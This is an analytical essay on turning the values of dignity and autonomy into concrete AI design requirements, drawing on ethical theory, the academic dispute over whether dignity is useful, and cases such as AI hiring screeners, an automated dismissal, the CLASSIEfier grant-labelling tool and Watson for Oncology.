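# Turning dignity and autonomy into design requirements for AI: ethical theory and the experience of affected people

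## Why can a team not build directly from a word such as dignity?

Design for values means deliberately building moral values into a technology while its makers can still change it. Researchers in human–computer interaction began doing this in the 1990s, and engineers have since applied the approach to web browsers, medical implants, energy systems and artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and professional bodies now ask AI developers to respect human dignity and personal autonomy, but an engineer cannot implement either word as it stands or test a finished system against it.

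Suppose a team is building a tool that screens CVs by scoring each application against the job and passing some applicants on to a recruiter. One of the team's instructions is that the system shall respect human dignity. The team still has to decide who rejects an applicant, whether she learns the reason, and whether she can ask a person to review her application.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, described AI hiring systems to job seekers by their error rate and five features of procedure. The AI could decide alone, screen applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or make suggestions to a human who decided. Each system also either had or lacked an explanation of the decision, a human evaluation on request from the start, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent audit for bias. That makes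 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 different systems, even without counting differences in error rate, and a team can't tell from the word "dignity" which one to build. Someone with a settled view of dignity will rule some out, perhaps every system in which the AI decides alone, but that choice comes from their own view of dignity, and a colleague with another view will rule out others.

Legislators have not settled the matter either, because they have chosen different features to require. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of certain recruitment systems once its deferred rules for high-risk systems apply. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, protects people from certain fully automated decisions, with exceptions, and entitles them to bring in a human and challenge the result. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have a bias audit and to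 tell candidates how to request an alternative process. But the employer need not provide that process, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a team could comply with the law and still leave applicants no way to reach a human.

### Values, norms and requirements

A *value* is something general that people consider important or good, such as dignity, privacy or safety. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) considers values too general and abstract to guide design directly, and places two levels beneath them in a diagram called a values hierarchy. A *norm* is a property or capability that a system should have to serve a value in a given setting. A *design requirement* is a concrete technical or organisational demand that someone can build and check. For the screening tool, "a rejected applicant can get a human to reconsider" would be a norm, and "every rejection message contains a working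 link to request re-review" would be a requirement.

European legislators went through all three levels in July 2026, when they banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake intimate images of real people. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, cites the victims' human dignity and personal autonomy among its reasons. The norm is much narrower than these values. A provider may not market a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without reasonable safeguards. At the third level, the amendment lists measures a developer could build, including training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. The drafters also had to decide which body parts count and what makes a depiction realistic, and they could not have derived any of these details from the word dignity alone.

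Two competent teams can start from the same value and finish with different design requirements, because the steps from one to the other are not deductions. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farm technology, goes from the value of autonomy to the norm that designers should not steer users' decisions. From that norm it derives requirements such as always revealing the available options and showing the pros and cons of each. The guide presents each step as a translation.

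Some of the difference comes from rival *conceptions* of a value, or competing accounts of what it is. In *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute retells an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. Designers who must protect privacy in a hospital record system might let authorised staff see only particular fields of data. A critic who thinks of privacy as control over information about oneself would, by default, give only the patient access. These designs are incompatible, though both are meant to protect privacy.

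The team must also decide whose dignity is at issue. *Stakeholders* are all the people a system affects, both direct stakeholders, who use it, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never do. The recruiter is a direct stakeholder of the screening tool. An applicant who only sends in a CV is an indirect stakeholder, though the tool can still keep her from getting the job. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) asks designers to give reasons for which groups they include and which they leave out.

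Values also differ in why they matter. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2022) separates *intrinsic* values, which are good in themselves, from *instrumental* values, which are good as a means to something else. Health, for example, is intrinsic, while transparency and ease of use are instrumental. A team that adds an explanation screen and stops there has supplied a means without checking that it serves any end. The classification is open to argument, since van de Poel, in a lecture reported by the Delft Design for Values Institute, suggested that privacy may matter because moral autonomy depends on it, which would make privacy instrumental.

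The experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on this distinction. They asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to choose between two hiring systems eight times. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The option of human re-review made respondents about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this effect varied by less than three points in either direction across the error rates. If respondents wanted an appeal only because it reverses mistakes, they should have wanted it more when mistakes were common. Putting a human in the decision made them about 27 points more likely to choose a system, roughly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, and this effect did not grow with the error rate either.

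This result is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that applicants value procedure only for correcting errors. The choices were hypothetical and the features cost nothing. Respondents may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that errs so often, which would hide a rise in how much they valued one. The result also does not show that applicants value an appeal for its own sake. If they want one because it expresses respect, they still value it as a means to something, though not to accuracy.

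### How common the undefined words are

The screening team's instruction is typical of AI ethics principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents of such principles, most of them published after 2016, and sorted their contents into eleven themes. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 and dignity in 13, and no theme appeared in all 84. The documents did not define dignity, apart from a remark that it belongs to humans and not to robots, but they listed things that it supposedly excludes, including harm, forced acceptance, automated classification, and dealing with an AI without knowing it. These exclusions have very different consequences for a CV screener. The team can disclose the AI with a notice on the application page, but a ban on automated classification would prevent it from building the product at all.

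A larger survey of 116 documents, published by the Council of Europe (2020), again found no principle common to all of them, and sharp disagreement over what developers should do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 documents. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) had already described programmers' frustration at how little abstract principles helped in their daily work, and cited a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. Intergovernmental texts follow the same pattern. The OECD lists "freedom, dignity and autonomy" among the values AI developers should respect, but defines none of them and asks for safeguards "appropriate to the context".

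The AI Act is the most important case because it is law. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) counted six uses of "dignity" in the Act, sometimes as a value and sometimes as a right, and found no definition. Recital 28 describes respect for human dignity as a value of the Union that manipulative AI contradicts. Recital 31 refers to a "right to dignity" that systems scoring people's social behaviour may violate. The right to human dignity appears again in recital 48, on classifying systems as high-risk, and in recital 58, on systems that decide who receives public benefits. Recital 27 comes closest to a design instruction, with AI that "respects human dignity and personal autonomy", but it is only summarising earlier, non-binding guidelines.

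All five passages are recitals, in which the legislature gives its reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, authorities and courts use them to interpret the binding articles. A maker of recruitment software therefore finds dignity in the Act mainly as a reason for duties, and has to look elsewhere for the duties themselves. Dignity can also support opposite conclusions. Rueda and colleagues note that writers have invoked it both to defend and to oppose care robots for older people.

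### Value sensitive design

The best-known method for closing this gap is *value sensitive design*. Batya Friedman and her colleagues say they have developed it since the mid-1990s, though Van de Poel dates its start to the 1980s. Its working definition of a value is "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on moral questions. Friedman and her colleagues divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats and combines throughout a project.

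Conceptual investigations are analytic or philosophical. The screening team would ask what it means to treat an applicant with dignity, and whether an instant automatic rejection can ever do so. Empirical investigations concern the people and the setting, and may use any social science method. The team might interview rejected applicants or count how often recruiters overrule a score. Technical investigations focus on the technology itself. Engineers could examine an existing screener to see which CV layouts it misreads, or design a new one around a value the team has already worked out. If they found that the software treats a career break as missing data, the team could ask applicants about this in interviews and consider whether it is compatible with treating them with dignity.

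*Design for values* is Van de Poel's umbrella term for value sensitive design and related approaches, such as value-based engineering, ethics-by-design and privacy-by-design. Practitioners of these approaches focus on moral values, address them early, and keep attending to them throughout the design process. They also assume that technology is not neutral, so its effects depend on its design as well as its use. Although there are many methods, Van de Poel finds few good examples in which a team carried several values through a whole design process and someone then systematically evaluated the result.

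### Three ethical theories

Conceptual work needs an account of what makes an action good or right. Designers mostly use three such accounts, which Bednar and Spiekermann summarise for this purpose.

*Utilitarianism* is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for the greatest number of people. Its classical defenders, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, understood the good as pleasure or well-being, and cost-benefit analysis developed from their thinking. A utilitarian on the screening team would weigh the hours that recruiters save against the harm to qualified people whom the tool rejects. The worry is that a large enough benefit to many could justify wronging a few. Some utilitarians respond by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way in that situation.

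*Deontology* is ethics based on duty. Immanuel Kant's test for an action is whether you could want the principle behind it to become a law for everyone, and an action that fails is wrong even if its results are good. Kant also held, as Rueda and colleagues note, that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. On such a view, an employer might owe every rejected applicant a reason, even if the reason improves nobody's chances. But universal principles are hard to apply to particular cases, and duties can conflict. For example, a full explanation to one applicant may reveal something about another.

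*Virtue ethics* starts from character. In this tradition, an honest person tells the truth because she is honest, not because a rule or a calculation demands it. Aristotle connected the virtues with a truly happy life and placed them between excess and deficiency. The theory shifts a design team's attention to how a tool affects the people around it. For example, a recruiter who sees only scores may lose the habit of reading applications patiently. Critics object that virtue ethics offers no straightforward guidance on what to do, but Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, considers its flexibility a strength in new circumstances.

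### Two sources, neither sufficient

A team that wants to define "dignity" can turn to moral philosophers, who have worked out what it might mean, or to the people the system will affect, who know what it is like to be treated with or without dignity.

A team that simply builds what applicants say they prefer may build in discrimination or fail to detect it. Van de Poel warns against taking stakeholders' values at face value, because some people find it important to treat others differently on the basis of gender, race or age, and that does not make discrimination valuable. Preferences can mislead a team even when applicants are not prejudiced. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers gave the independent bias audit the least weight of all the procedural features, about 7 percentage points. Their ranking is understandable, because an audit examines outcomes across many cases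 and gives the individual applicant nothing to invoke. But a team that followed it could drop the one feature meant to detect discrimination between groups. The team also could not infer from these choices that the applicants were seeking dignity. The researchers did not measure it, and they write that standing, dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the pattern they observed.

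Van de Poel wants stakeholders' values scrutinized, possibly in a shared moral deliberation, with room for values that no stakeholder has mentioned. He does not conclude that designers should decide for everyone else.

Philosophy alone, without stakeholders, is not enough either. The theories disagree, and Van de Poel thinks a design method should not commit to one of them while people disagree about values and are unsure what morality demands. Some critics fault value sensitive design for lacking a normative basis, and others for assuming universal values too readily. Even a team that agreed on a theory would lack facts that only some applicants know. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 blind and low-vision job seekers for about an hour each. Participants reported that AI hiring systems misrepresented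 their professional identities and put them through dehumanizing exchanges without context, and some chose to avoid certain systems. For these applicants, taking part in hiring at all can depend on a form that does not time out, a security check that does not block a screen reader, and software that interprets their CV accurately. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such failures are, but they give the screening team a list of things to test that it could not have derived from Kant's ethics.

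## What does dignity mean, and can a team use it?

Philosophers use the word "dignity" for at least two things, and a design team has to know which one its instructions refer to. *Intrinsic dignity* is the worth that every person has simply as a person, and nobody can lose it. *Status dignity* is standing that depends on a person's role, conduct or treatment by others, so it can rise and fall. Rueda and colleagues draw the distinction partly from the chapter *Dignity* (2023) by Stahl, Doris Schroeder and Rowena Rodrigues.

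The three forms of status dignity are rank, comportment and merit. Rank is the oldest. In this aristocratic sense, people had dignity if they held a high position and lived up to it, and Machiavelli thought it came with an old bloodline. Comportment, or manners and bearing, is open to people without rank. Dostoevsky describes two poor women with gloves full of holes who have a special dignity because they know how to wear them. People earn merit by acting virtuously, and Stahl's example is Nelson Mandela's fortitude in prison. None of the three gives much guidance for designing public software, because a benefits office that honoured dignity in these senses, by favouring people of high rank, good manners or outstanding virtue, would be discriminating.

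Intrinsic dignity has two main sources in Western thought. In Christian teaching, human beings have dignity because God created them in his image. Kant held that it comes from their rational nature and their moral autonomy, meaning their capacity to give themselves moral rules, and that even a vicious person keeps it. The two accounts agree about most of the people a system will affect, but they can differ in some cases. If dignity depends on reason, a Kantian has to explain why a care-home resident with advanced dementia still has it. The Kantian account may also extend beyond humans, and the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon has argued that an AI with the right properties could have dignity.

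### How can anyone violate what nobody can lose?

Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable and in the next sentence requires the state to protect it. Taken literally, the requirement is pointless, because nothing can damage what is inviolable. Rueda and colleagues find the same puzzle in the campaign against autonomous weapons. Campaigners say these weapons threaten human dignity, but a soldier's intrinsic dignity is the same whether a person or a machine fires the weapon.

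On Rueda and colleagues' charitable reading, people who say that someone violated a person's dignity most likely mean that someone treated the person *as if* they had none, even though they still had it. This reading helps a design team because the team can observe and change how a person is treated, whereas dignity itself is invisible. Since a program can't form an opinion about anyone's worth, "treatment" here means how the program and the organisation that runs it together treat people.

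Status dignity raises no such puzzle, since humiliation can lower a person's standing. But a critic who says an AI system harms status dignity still has to specify the harm, and one who relies on the "as if" reading has to explain which treatment counts.

### Three violations and one dismissal

The philosopher Moshe Halbertal distinguishes three ways of violating dignity, and a design roadmap built on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses his list. *Humiliation* makes a person helpless or insignificant and takes away their control over how others see them. *Instrumentalization* treats a person as an exchangeable means to someone else's end. *Rejection of one's gift* treats what a person can contribute as superfluous.

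Each of these requires something different from an automated dismissal system like the one Stahl's chapter describes. In 2017 Ibrahim Diallo's access card stopped working at his office in Los Angeles. Staff received automated messages, in red, instructing them to disable his accounts, revoke his access and escort him from the building. His manager could find no reason for any of this, but security staff walked Diallo out "like a thief", as he put it. Three weeks later the manager traced the problem to an employee who had left the company without approving an action, and reinstated Diallo.

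Most of the humiliation came from the escort. Colleagues who saw it had reason to think Diallo had done something wrong, and he had no way to correct them. A suitable norm is that the system never exposes employees to public suspicion before a person has confirmed there are grounds for it. The design requirement could be that the software sends nothing to security and leaves the door card working until a named manager has confirmed the dismissal and spoken to the employee in private.

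Even if the dismissal had been private, it could still have instrumentalized Diallo. The software treated him as a record with a missing approval, and it would have treated any other record with the same gap the same way. The relevant norm is that a dismissal needs a reason that concerns the employee and that the employee can answer. To meet this norm, the software would query the manager when an approval was missing, and every termination order would state a reason that the employee could contest before the order took effect.

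Diallo's reinstatement suggests that his manager wanted the work he was doing, but the process took no account of it. To avoid rejecting his gift, someone would have to consider what he contributed before ending his employment. The system could prompt his supervisor to confirm whether the work was continuing and show a summary of it to whoever decides. This demand is the most open to dispute, because every redundancy rejects somebody's contribution and an employer who closes a department has not necessarily wronged anyone. It is also independent of the other two, since an employer could dismiss someone privately, courteously and for a stated reason, such as cost, without looking at what the person did.

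Stahl's chapter argues that the concept of dignity doesn't help in Diallo's case. It considers it obvious that nobody should lose a job and be treated like a criminal because a system is opaque, so there is no dilemma for dignity to resolve. It adds that unfair dismissals also happen without AI, since almost half of the Australian employees who claimed unfair dismissal between 2001 and 2015 won. The chapter recommends making such systems understandable and having them work with people.

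That is right about the verdict, but a team also needs to know which faults to repair. Even if a perfectly transparent system had told Diallo exactly why the guards were coming, they would still have marched him out in front of his colleagues. On Halbertal's list, the escort is a separate fault that needs its own repair. *What algorithms cannot manage* is about algorithmic management, the use of software for hiring, pay and performance decisions, where the same question arises for whole workforces. Someone could still reply, as others have before, that damage to Diallo's reputation is reason enough to stop the escort, without mentioning dignity.

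### The case against the word

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* titled "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that the word means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, so ethicists could drop it without losing anything. Her argument suggests a test, which is deleting "dignity" from a sentence and checking whether any meaning is lost. Stahl's chapter applies this test to a review of healthcare robots, which found that the tasks older people wanted from a robot mostly pointed towards "maintaining independence and dignity". The phrase still describes the benefit without "and dignity".

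Macklin started the current dispute over dignity, but Schopenhauer had already mocked the word as a shibboleth in the nineteenth century. *Digital Dignity* (Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley, 2024) revives his term to ask what dignity does in European digital policy. The most telling case for a design team comes from Canada, where the Supreme Court had used human dignity as a test in discrimination claims but gave it up in 2008. The judges wrote that the notion was abstract, subjective and difficult to apply, and that it had become an extra burden on the equality claimants it was supposed to protect.

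Rueda and twelve co-authors, including Stahl, brought the argument to AI ethics in the journal *Patterns* in March 2025. They complain that writers rarely say which conception of dignity they mean and often use the word in place of more concrete values. A United Nations report on governing AI, for example, links dignity to eleven concerns, from nudging and surveillance to prosecution and AI-assisted targeting. For a developer, the word "dignity" adds nothing to that list.

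Critics also object that appeals to dignity end discussion. Such appeals provoke strong feelings and often come without reasons, which makes dignity a good campaign slogan. Dignity also carries unusual legal force. In 2004 a German court condemned police officers who had threatened a kidnapper to make him reveal where he was holding an 11-year-old boy, though they feared that the boy was starving. The court put the kidnapper's dignity above everything else, including what the police saw as the boy's right to life. Stahl's chapter accepts this precedence for extreme violations such as torture and slavery. In a debate about care robots, however, it argues that dignity should be one value among equals, because giving it precedence would push aside safety, privacy, autonomy and the robots' benefits.

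Care robots are also Rueda and colleagues' example of dignity being used on both sides of an argument. They cite a 2014 paper by Amanda Sharkey, which distinguished three kinds of robot. Sharkey thought that assistive robots could increase older people's dignity by helping them to move about and meet others, and that monitoring robots could do so by letting them live at home for longer. Companion robots, such as a robotic pet seal, might infantilise older people in the eyes of their carers or undermine their self-respect if the robots replaced human company. The example is weaker than it looks, because these judgements concern different machines and do not contradict each other. A team could even base design decisions on them.

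Macklin's test gives a less clear result for the robotic seal than for the independence of older people. In 2016, Stahl and Mark Coeckelbergh, another of the thirteen, examined care robots without mentioning dignity. They asked whether cold, mechanical care turns people into objects. But as Stahl's own chapter points out, the prohibition on treating people as objects is Kant's account of dignity, so they were still using the concept.

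### Two replies

In *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, Green replied to Rueda and colleagues within weeks, arguing that a complicated word needs clarifying and that throwing it away is like operating with a machete. He also argued that philosophical objections miss the role of dignity in human rights law, where it is a political tool for preventing atrocities. But Green attacks a stronger position than Rueda and colleagues took, since they asked for an end to unspecific uses and allowed that legitimate ones may exist. His political point also does little for engineers, who need a fixed meaning to write a specification. Negotiators from very different traditions could agree on dignity partly because its meaning was left open.

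Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues replied in *Patterns* itself in November 2025 with *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*. They accept that writers have used the word carelessly, and ask writers to state which type of dignity they mean and whether they are concerned with the designer's conduct or the user's experience. These can differ. For instance, a firm might take features that made customers in one country feel respected and copy them into a product for another country. The firm believes it is showing respect, but the new customers conclude that nobody thought about them.

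To keep appeals to dignity from ending discussion, Lamberton and colleagues concede that dignity may rank below scientific discovery or efficiency in some settings. On Kant's account, nobody may trade a person's dignity for efficiency, so anyone who means intrinsic dignity would have to reject this ranking. It makes sense only for something that comes in degrees, such as how respected a user feels.

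They also argue that AI is complex enough to need a complex concept, drawing on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that whatever controls a system needs as much variety in its responses as the system has in its behaviour. An AI system, unlike a stapler, raises many questions at once, including questions of fairness and voice. That is a good reason to consider many values, but a list of values narrower than dignity would also provide the variety.

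### Would narrower values do the same work?

Part of the reply draws on measurement theory. Some qualities have *reflective* indicators, which are effects of the quality and so tend to rise and fall together. For example, a fever raises the reading on every thermometer used to measure it, so one thermometer is enough. Other qualities are made up of *formative* elements, which need not rise and fall together.

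Lamberton and colleagues think that dignity, like socioeconomic status, has several elements, including autonomy, equality and fairness. Income alone can't measure socioeconomic status, because education and occupation also contribute to it. A priest, for example, may have a doctorate and a small salary. A team that replaced dignity with autonomy would make the same mistake as a sociologist who looked only at pay. The elements of dignity may also differ between settings, just as the sources of social standing differ between countries.

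This defeats the proposal to replace dignity everywhere with a single narrower value, but Rueda and colleagues did not propose that. They want each argument to name the values at stake, and there could be several. The comparison with socioeconomic status also weakens Lamberton and colleagues' case. A sociologist who has recorded income, education and occupation can analyse them separately without the combined index, and often learns more by doing so. If dignity were only the sum of its elements, a team that had specified all of them could likewise leave out dignity.

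So the reply depends on the further claim that dignity has a meaning beyond its elements. Lamberton and colleagues assert this and propose measuring dignity and its elements separately to see how they are connected, but they report no such results. One could test the claim by asking workers whom a system has fired how fairly treated, free and well informed they felt, and then whether they felt that their employer had respected their dignity. If the answers about dignity helped predict, for example, who took legal action, even after accounting for the other answers, the broader concept would be useful in addition to its elements.

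Even before anyone runs that study, teams have a practical reason to use the word "dignity", because no team can be sure that its list of narrower values is complete. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) argues that a system can be fair, just and safe in some sense and still be exploitative or coercive. If users rate a system highly on every listed value but say that it treated them without dignity, the team knows that something is missing and can ask them what it is. Dignity then serves as a check on the list, while the requirements still come from the listed values.

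### Measuring whether people feel respected

Such a check needs a way to measure felt dignity. *Measuring felt respect for dignity in service interactions*, a working paper on the website of the research organisation IDinsight, introduces a five-item survey about one specific, recent interaction with a provider. Respondents say whether they felt the provider treated them with dignity and listened to their requests, and whether they felt respected, valued and supported.

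The researchers tested the items on 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China, asking about medical staff, financial services, and police or security forces. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises as answers to different items move together, was 0.91 overall and above 0.7 in every country, type of service and demographic subgroup. In the terms of the *Patterns* exchange, the five items behave like reflective indicators, as expected if they all measure one feeling.

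High consistency is easier to reach when the items are near-synonyms, as "respected" and "valued" almost are. Correlations with older scales, which measure things such as happiness, self-efficacy and self-dehumanization, were mixed, ranging from 0.1 to 0.8. Two scales that correlate at 0.1 share only 1% of their variation. More reassuringly, scores did not track a scale of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good.

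Lamberton and colleagues also cite the Dignity Scale, which Pirson, Piedmont, Nagy and Hicks published in 2023 to measure "intrinsic value within social contexts". People can report whether others recognise their intrinsic dignity, but no questionnaire can measure how much of it they have, because by definition everyone has the same amount.

A hiring team could give the five items to applicants rejected by two versions of its screening tool and compare their answers. Wang and colleagues could have used something similar to test whether job seekers wanted human review for the sake of dignity. IDinsight's *Shaping responsible AI with dignity* recommends that evaluators of AI ask how people experience a tool as well as whether it is reliable. But the survey was tested on encounters with service providers such as doctors and police officers, so someone would have to check whether "I felt supported"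 makes sense to a person whose only contact was an automated email.

Whether people feel respected can also be a misleading guide to how they were treated. An applicant may feel respected because she received a considerate message, even though the system never assessed her CV properly. Another applicant may resent a careful and fair rejection. A team therefore has to examine how people were treated as well as how they felt.

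### The Dignity Lens and CLASSIEfier

The Dignity Lens is a set of questions meant to examine how people are treated. Lorenn Ruster, who co-wrote the reply in *Patterns*, developed it in 2021 with Thea Snow of the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit organisation that works with governments. Their paper *Applying a dignity lens to government AI Ethics instruments* defines dignity as people's inherent value and inherent vulnerability, and also as a desire to be seen, heard and treated fairly. Nobody can lose their inherent value, but other people can easily frustrate that desire, so the two belong in one definition only if people's value is the reason to honour the desire.

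Snow and Ruster take ten elements of dignity from the writer Donna Hicks, including acceptance of identity, inclusion, safety and fairness. In *The Ten Essential Elements of Dignity*, safety covers humiliation as well as bodily harm. Snow and Ruster use the Lens to ask which of the ten elements something addresses, and whether it does so by preventing violations, remedying them or promoting dignity. For fairness, a government might prevent violations by enforcing discrimination law, remedy them by letting people challenge an algorithm's decision, and promote dignity by hiring staff from different backgrounds. Snow and Ruster applied these questions to the AI ethics documents of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and found one explicit mention of dignity, in the British text. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *Exploring the role of dignity in government AI Ethics instruments*,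 all three governments concentrated on protection and did less to promote dignity.

The Lens was applied to documents first and then to CLASSIEfier, software that labels grant applications by subject and by the people they are meant to help. The Australian social enterprise Our Community built it for SmartyGrants, its platform for organisations that give out grants. CLASSIEfier looks for keywords, and each category has some that identify it, some that supply context and some that rule it out. Our Community's web page *CLASSIEfier* puts its accuracy at 80% and gives an example of a mistake, an application for a fête at a Catholic school labelled "Religion".

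SmartyGrants' *Ethical considerations in multilabel text classifications* describes a hypothetical group that applies for money to create a shared space for migrant mothers and their children. Software files the application under aerospace engineering because of the word "space", and the funder rejects it as ineligible. In the Lens's terms, this is a failure of fairness and inclusion. Words that rule out the aerospace category would help prevent it, a right to correct the label would remedy it, and inviting migrant groups to help write the vocabulary would promote dignity.

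Paola Oliva-Altamirano, who built CLASSIEfier and directs data science at Our Community, worked through the tool's development with Ruster after its main decisions had been made. They sorted those decisions by element of dignity, by stage of development, and by whether each protected or promoted dignity. Ruster (2022) reports in *The ethics of automated classification* that the exercise gave the team a common language and a record of its decisions, and drew attention to elements it had not considered. Ruster also added the stages of AI development to the Lens as a result. The exercise left Oliva-Altamirano asking whose dignity to consider, which a list of elements does not answer. The funder uses the tool, the applicant supplies the text, and the migrant mothers mentioned in that text may not know the tool exists.

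None of these benefits involved changing how CLASSIEfier labels grants. The team had already studied its biases and published the results in May 2021, almost eleven months before the Dignity Lens paper, according to SmartyGrants' *Latest News*. The Dignity Lens had a clearer effect on the company's procedures. *SmartyGrants a case study in keeping AI tools human* (Schulz, 2026), an article on the company's own site, describes reviews in which teams write down a tool's purpose, intended users, possible failures and effects on people. Staff may now delay a release if they need to. Oliva-Altamirano considers this important because she thinks ethics becomes superficial when people run out of time. Under SmartyGrants' *AI Transparency Statement* (2026), a feature that fails its Dignity Lens review does not proceed, although the statement gives no criterion for passing.

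The evidence that the Lens works comes almost entirely from people who made it or used it on their own product. Oliva-Altamirano was assessing her own tool, and Ruster was assessing her own framework. They also wrote the later journal article, *The Dignity Lens* (2025), with Katherine Daniell. Lamberton and colleagues, including Ruster, cited that article as evidence that dignity is practically useful. Insiders' accounts of the discussions are worth having because they know why a team made each decision. But a team's continued use of the Lens shows only that the team finds it helpful, not that applicants are treated any better. An ordinary ethics checklist might have prompted the same conversations. Moore (2026), in *Designing for dignity*, has since proposed another framework, with five principles and a spectrum for judging design choices, so a team now has to choose between frameworks without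 a comparison to go on.

A team could start by asking applicants, perhaps with the five survey items. Applicants still have limited control over CLASSIEfier, because funders decide whether to switch it on and applicants can correct a label only "where permitted". CLASSIEfier is also easy to review, because anyone with access to its keyword rules can find out why it produced a label. SmartyGrants expects to release its first feature built on a large language model by early 2027, and its reviewers will then have to ask the same questions about a system that has no keyword list to inspect.

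## What does autonomy mean, and what would each meaning require of a system?

People use "autonomy" to mean at least three different things. Ruth Macklin thought ethicists could replace "dignity" with respect for persons or for their autonomy, but that would help a design team only if "autonomy" were the clearer word.

Engineers call a car or a weapon autonomous when it carries out a task without step-by-step human control. This autonomy belongs to the machine, and increasing it can either reduce or increase a person's own autonomy. A self-driving car takes decisions away from a driver, but it might let a blind passenger travel alone.

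*Moral autonomy*, in Kant's sense, is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Kant thought this law could not depend on a person's desires or particular situation, so it has to be the same for everyone. *Personal autonomy* is governing one's life by one's own values and reasons, including in matters that morality doesn't settle. For example, a cancer patient may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital without thinking everyone should. Kant's view gives her doctors a reason to respect her as someone who can reason. But a software team deciding which treatment to show her first needs a conception of personal autonomy, because Kant's moral law doesn't determine that choice.

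The encyclopedia also distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is a status that most adults have and that protects them from having others decide for them, while few people, if any, achieve ideal autonomy. A team that confused the two might make patients prove how reflective they are before letting them choose.

### A ranking of cancer treatments

IBM's Watson for Oncology program used details from a cancer patient's record, such as age and tumour stage, to rank treatments for that patient. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. The doctor saw a list in three colours: green for recommended treatments, amber for ones to consider and red for those not recommended.

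McDougall (2019) argued in *Computer knows best?* that Watson imposed a value on patients when it ranked their treatments by how well they prolonged life. Some patients with a terminal disease would choose comfort over further chemotherapy. McDougall called the value generic because it was the same for every patient, and covert because doctors and patients might mistake the top-ranked treatment for the medically correct one.

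A ranking can contain a value that nobody has stated. Suppose treatment A gives a patient an expected 24 months of life, 6 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives her 20 months, 1 of them with severe side effects. A ranking by survival puts A first. Let *w* be what a month with severe side effects is worth to her, if a month without them is worth 1. Treatment A is then worth 18 + 6*w* and treatment B is worth 19 + *w*, so A is better for her only if *w* is above 0.2. Ranking by survival alone amounts to setting *w* at 1 for every patient.

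Even "survival" requires a choice about what to measure. McDougall describes Watson's value as maximising lifespan, but the program reported disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without signs of the cancer. The two measures differ because a treatment can delay a cancer's return without lengthening the patient's life.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disputed McDougall's argument in the same journal. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) distinguishes decision support from decision-making. Watson offered advice, and at least in theory the doctor and patient kept the authority to decide. But the paper also describes a continuum between the two, because Watson supported the decision partly by working out its own answer, and a hospital could give that answer as little or as much weight as it liked.

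McDougall had anticipated this defence. Watson already gave doctors information about side effects, which they could discuss with the patient, but by then she could only respond to a list ranked according to somebody else's values. McDougall wants the patient's own values to determine the ranking. Studies of Watson mostly did not measure how much the ranking matters in practice. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 of them and reports that agreement between Watson and teams of clinicians ranged from 23% to 96%. Even perfect agreement would not resolve McDougall's objection, since the software and the doctors could share a preference for long survival.

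### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin both thought that autonomy depends on a person's attitude towards their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as have another round of chemotherapy, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Pomona College notes on Frankfurt's 1971 article illustrate the difference with an addict who takes a drug but does not want the craving to move him. His will is not free, because it is not the will he wants to have. A "wanton", who has no view about which of his desires should move him to act, also lacks free will.

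A cancer patient can be in a position like the addict's if she agrees to a gruelling treatment out of panic but wishes panic were not her motive.

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) also requires people to identify with what motivates them, and sets conditions on how they come to do so. The main condition, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*, is that no outside influence may make the process alien to the person. Someone who has come to endorse a desire through manipulation or hypnosis would not meet this condition.

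On this view, the treatment software should give the patient time to reflect. It could ask what she wants from treatment before it shows any list, let her take the questions home, and ask them again at the next appointment. Dworkin's condition also applies to the display. If the team uses red for shorter survival, the colour may frighten her away from a treatment she would endorse when calmer.

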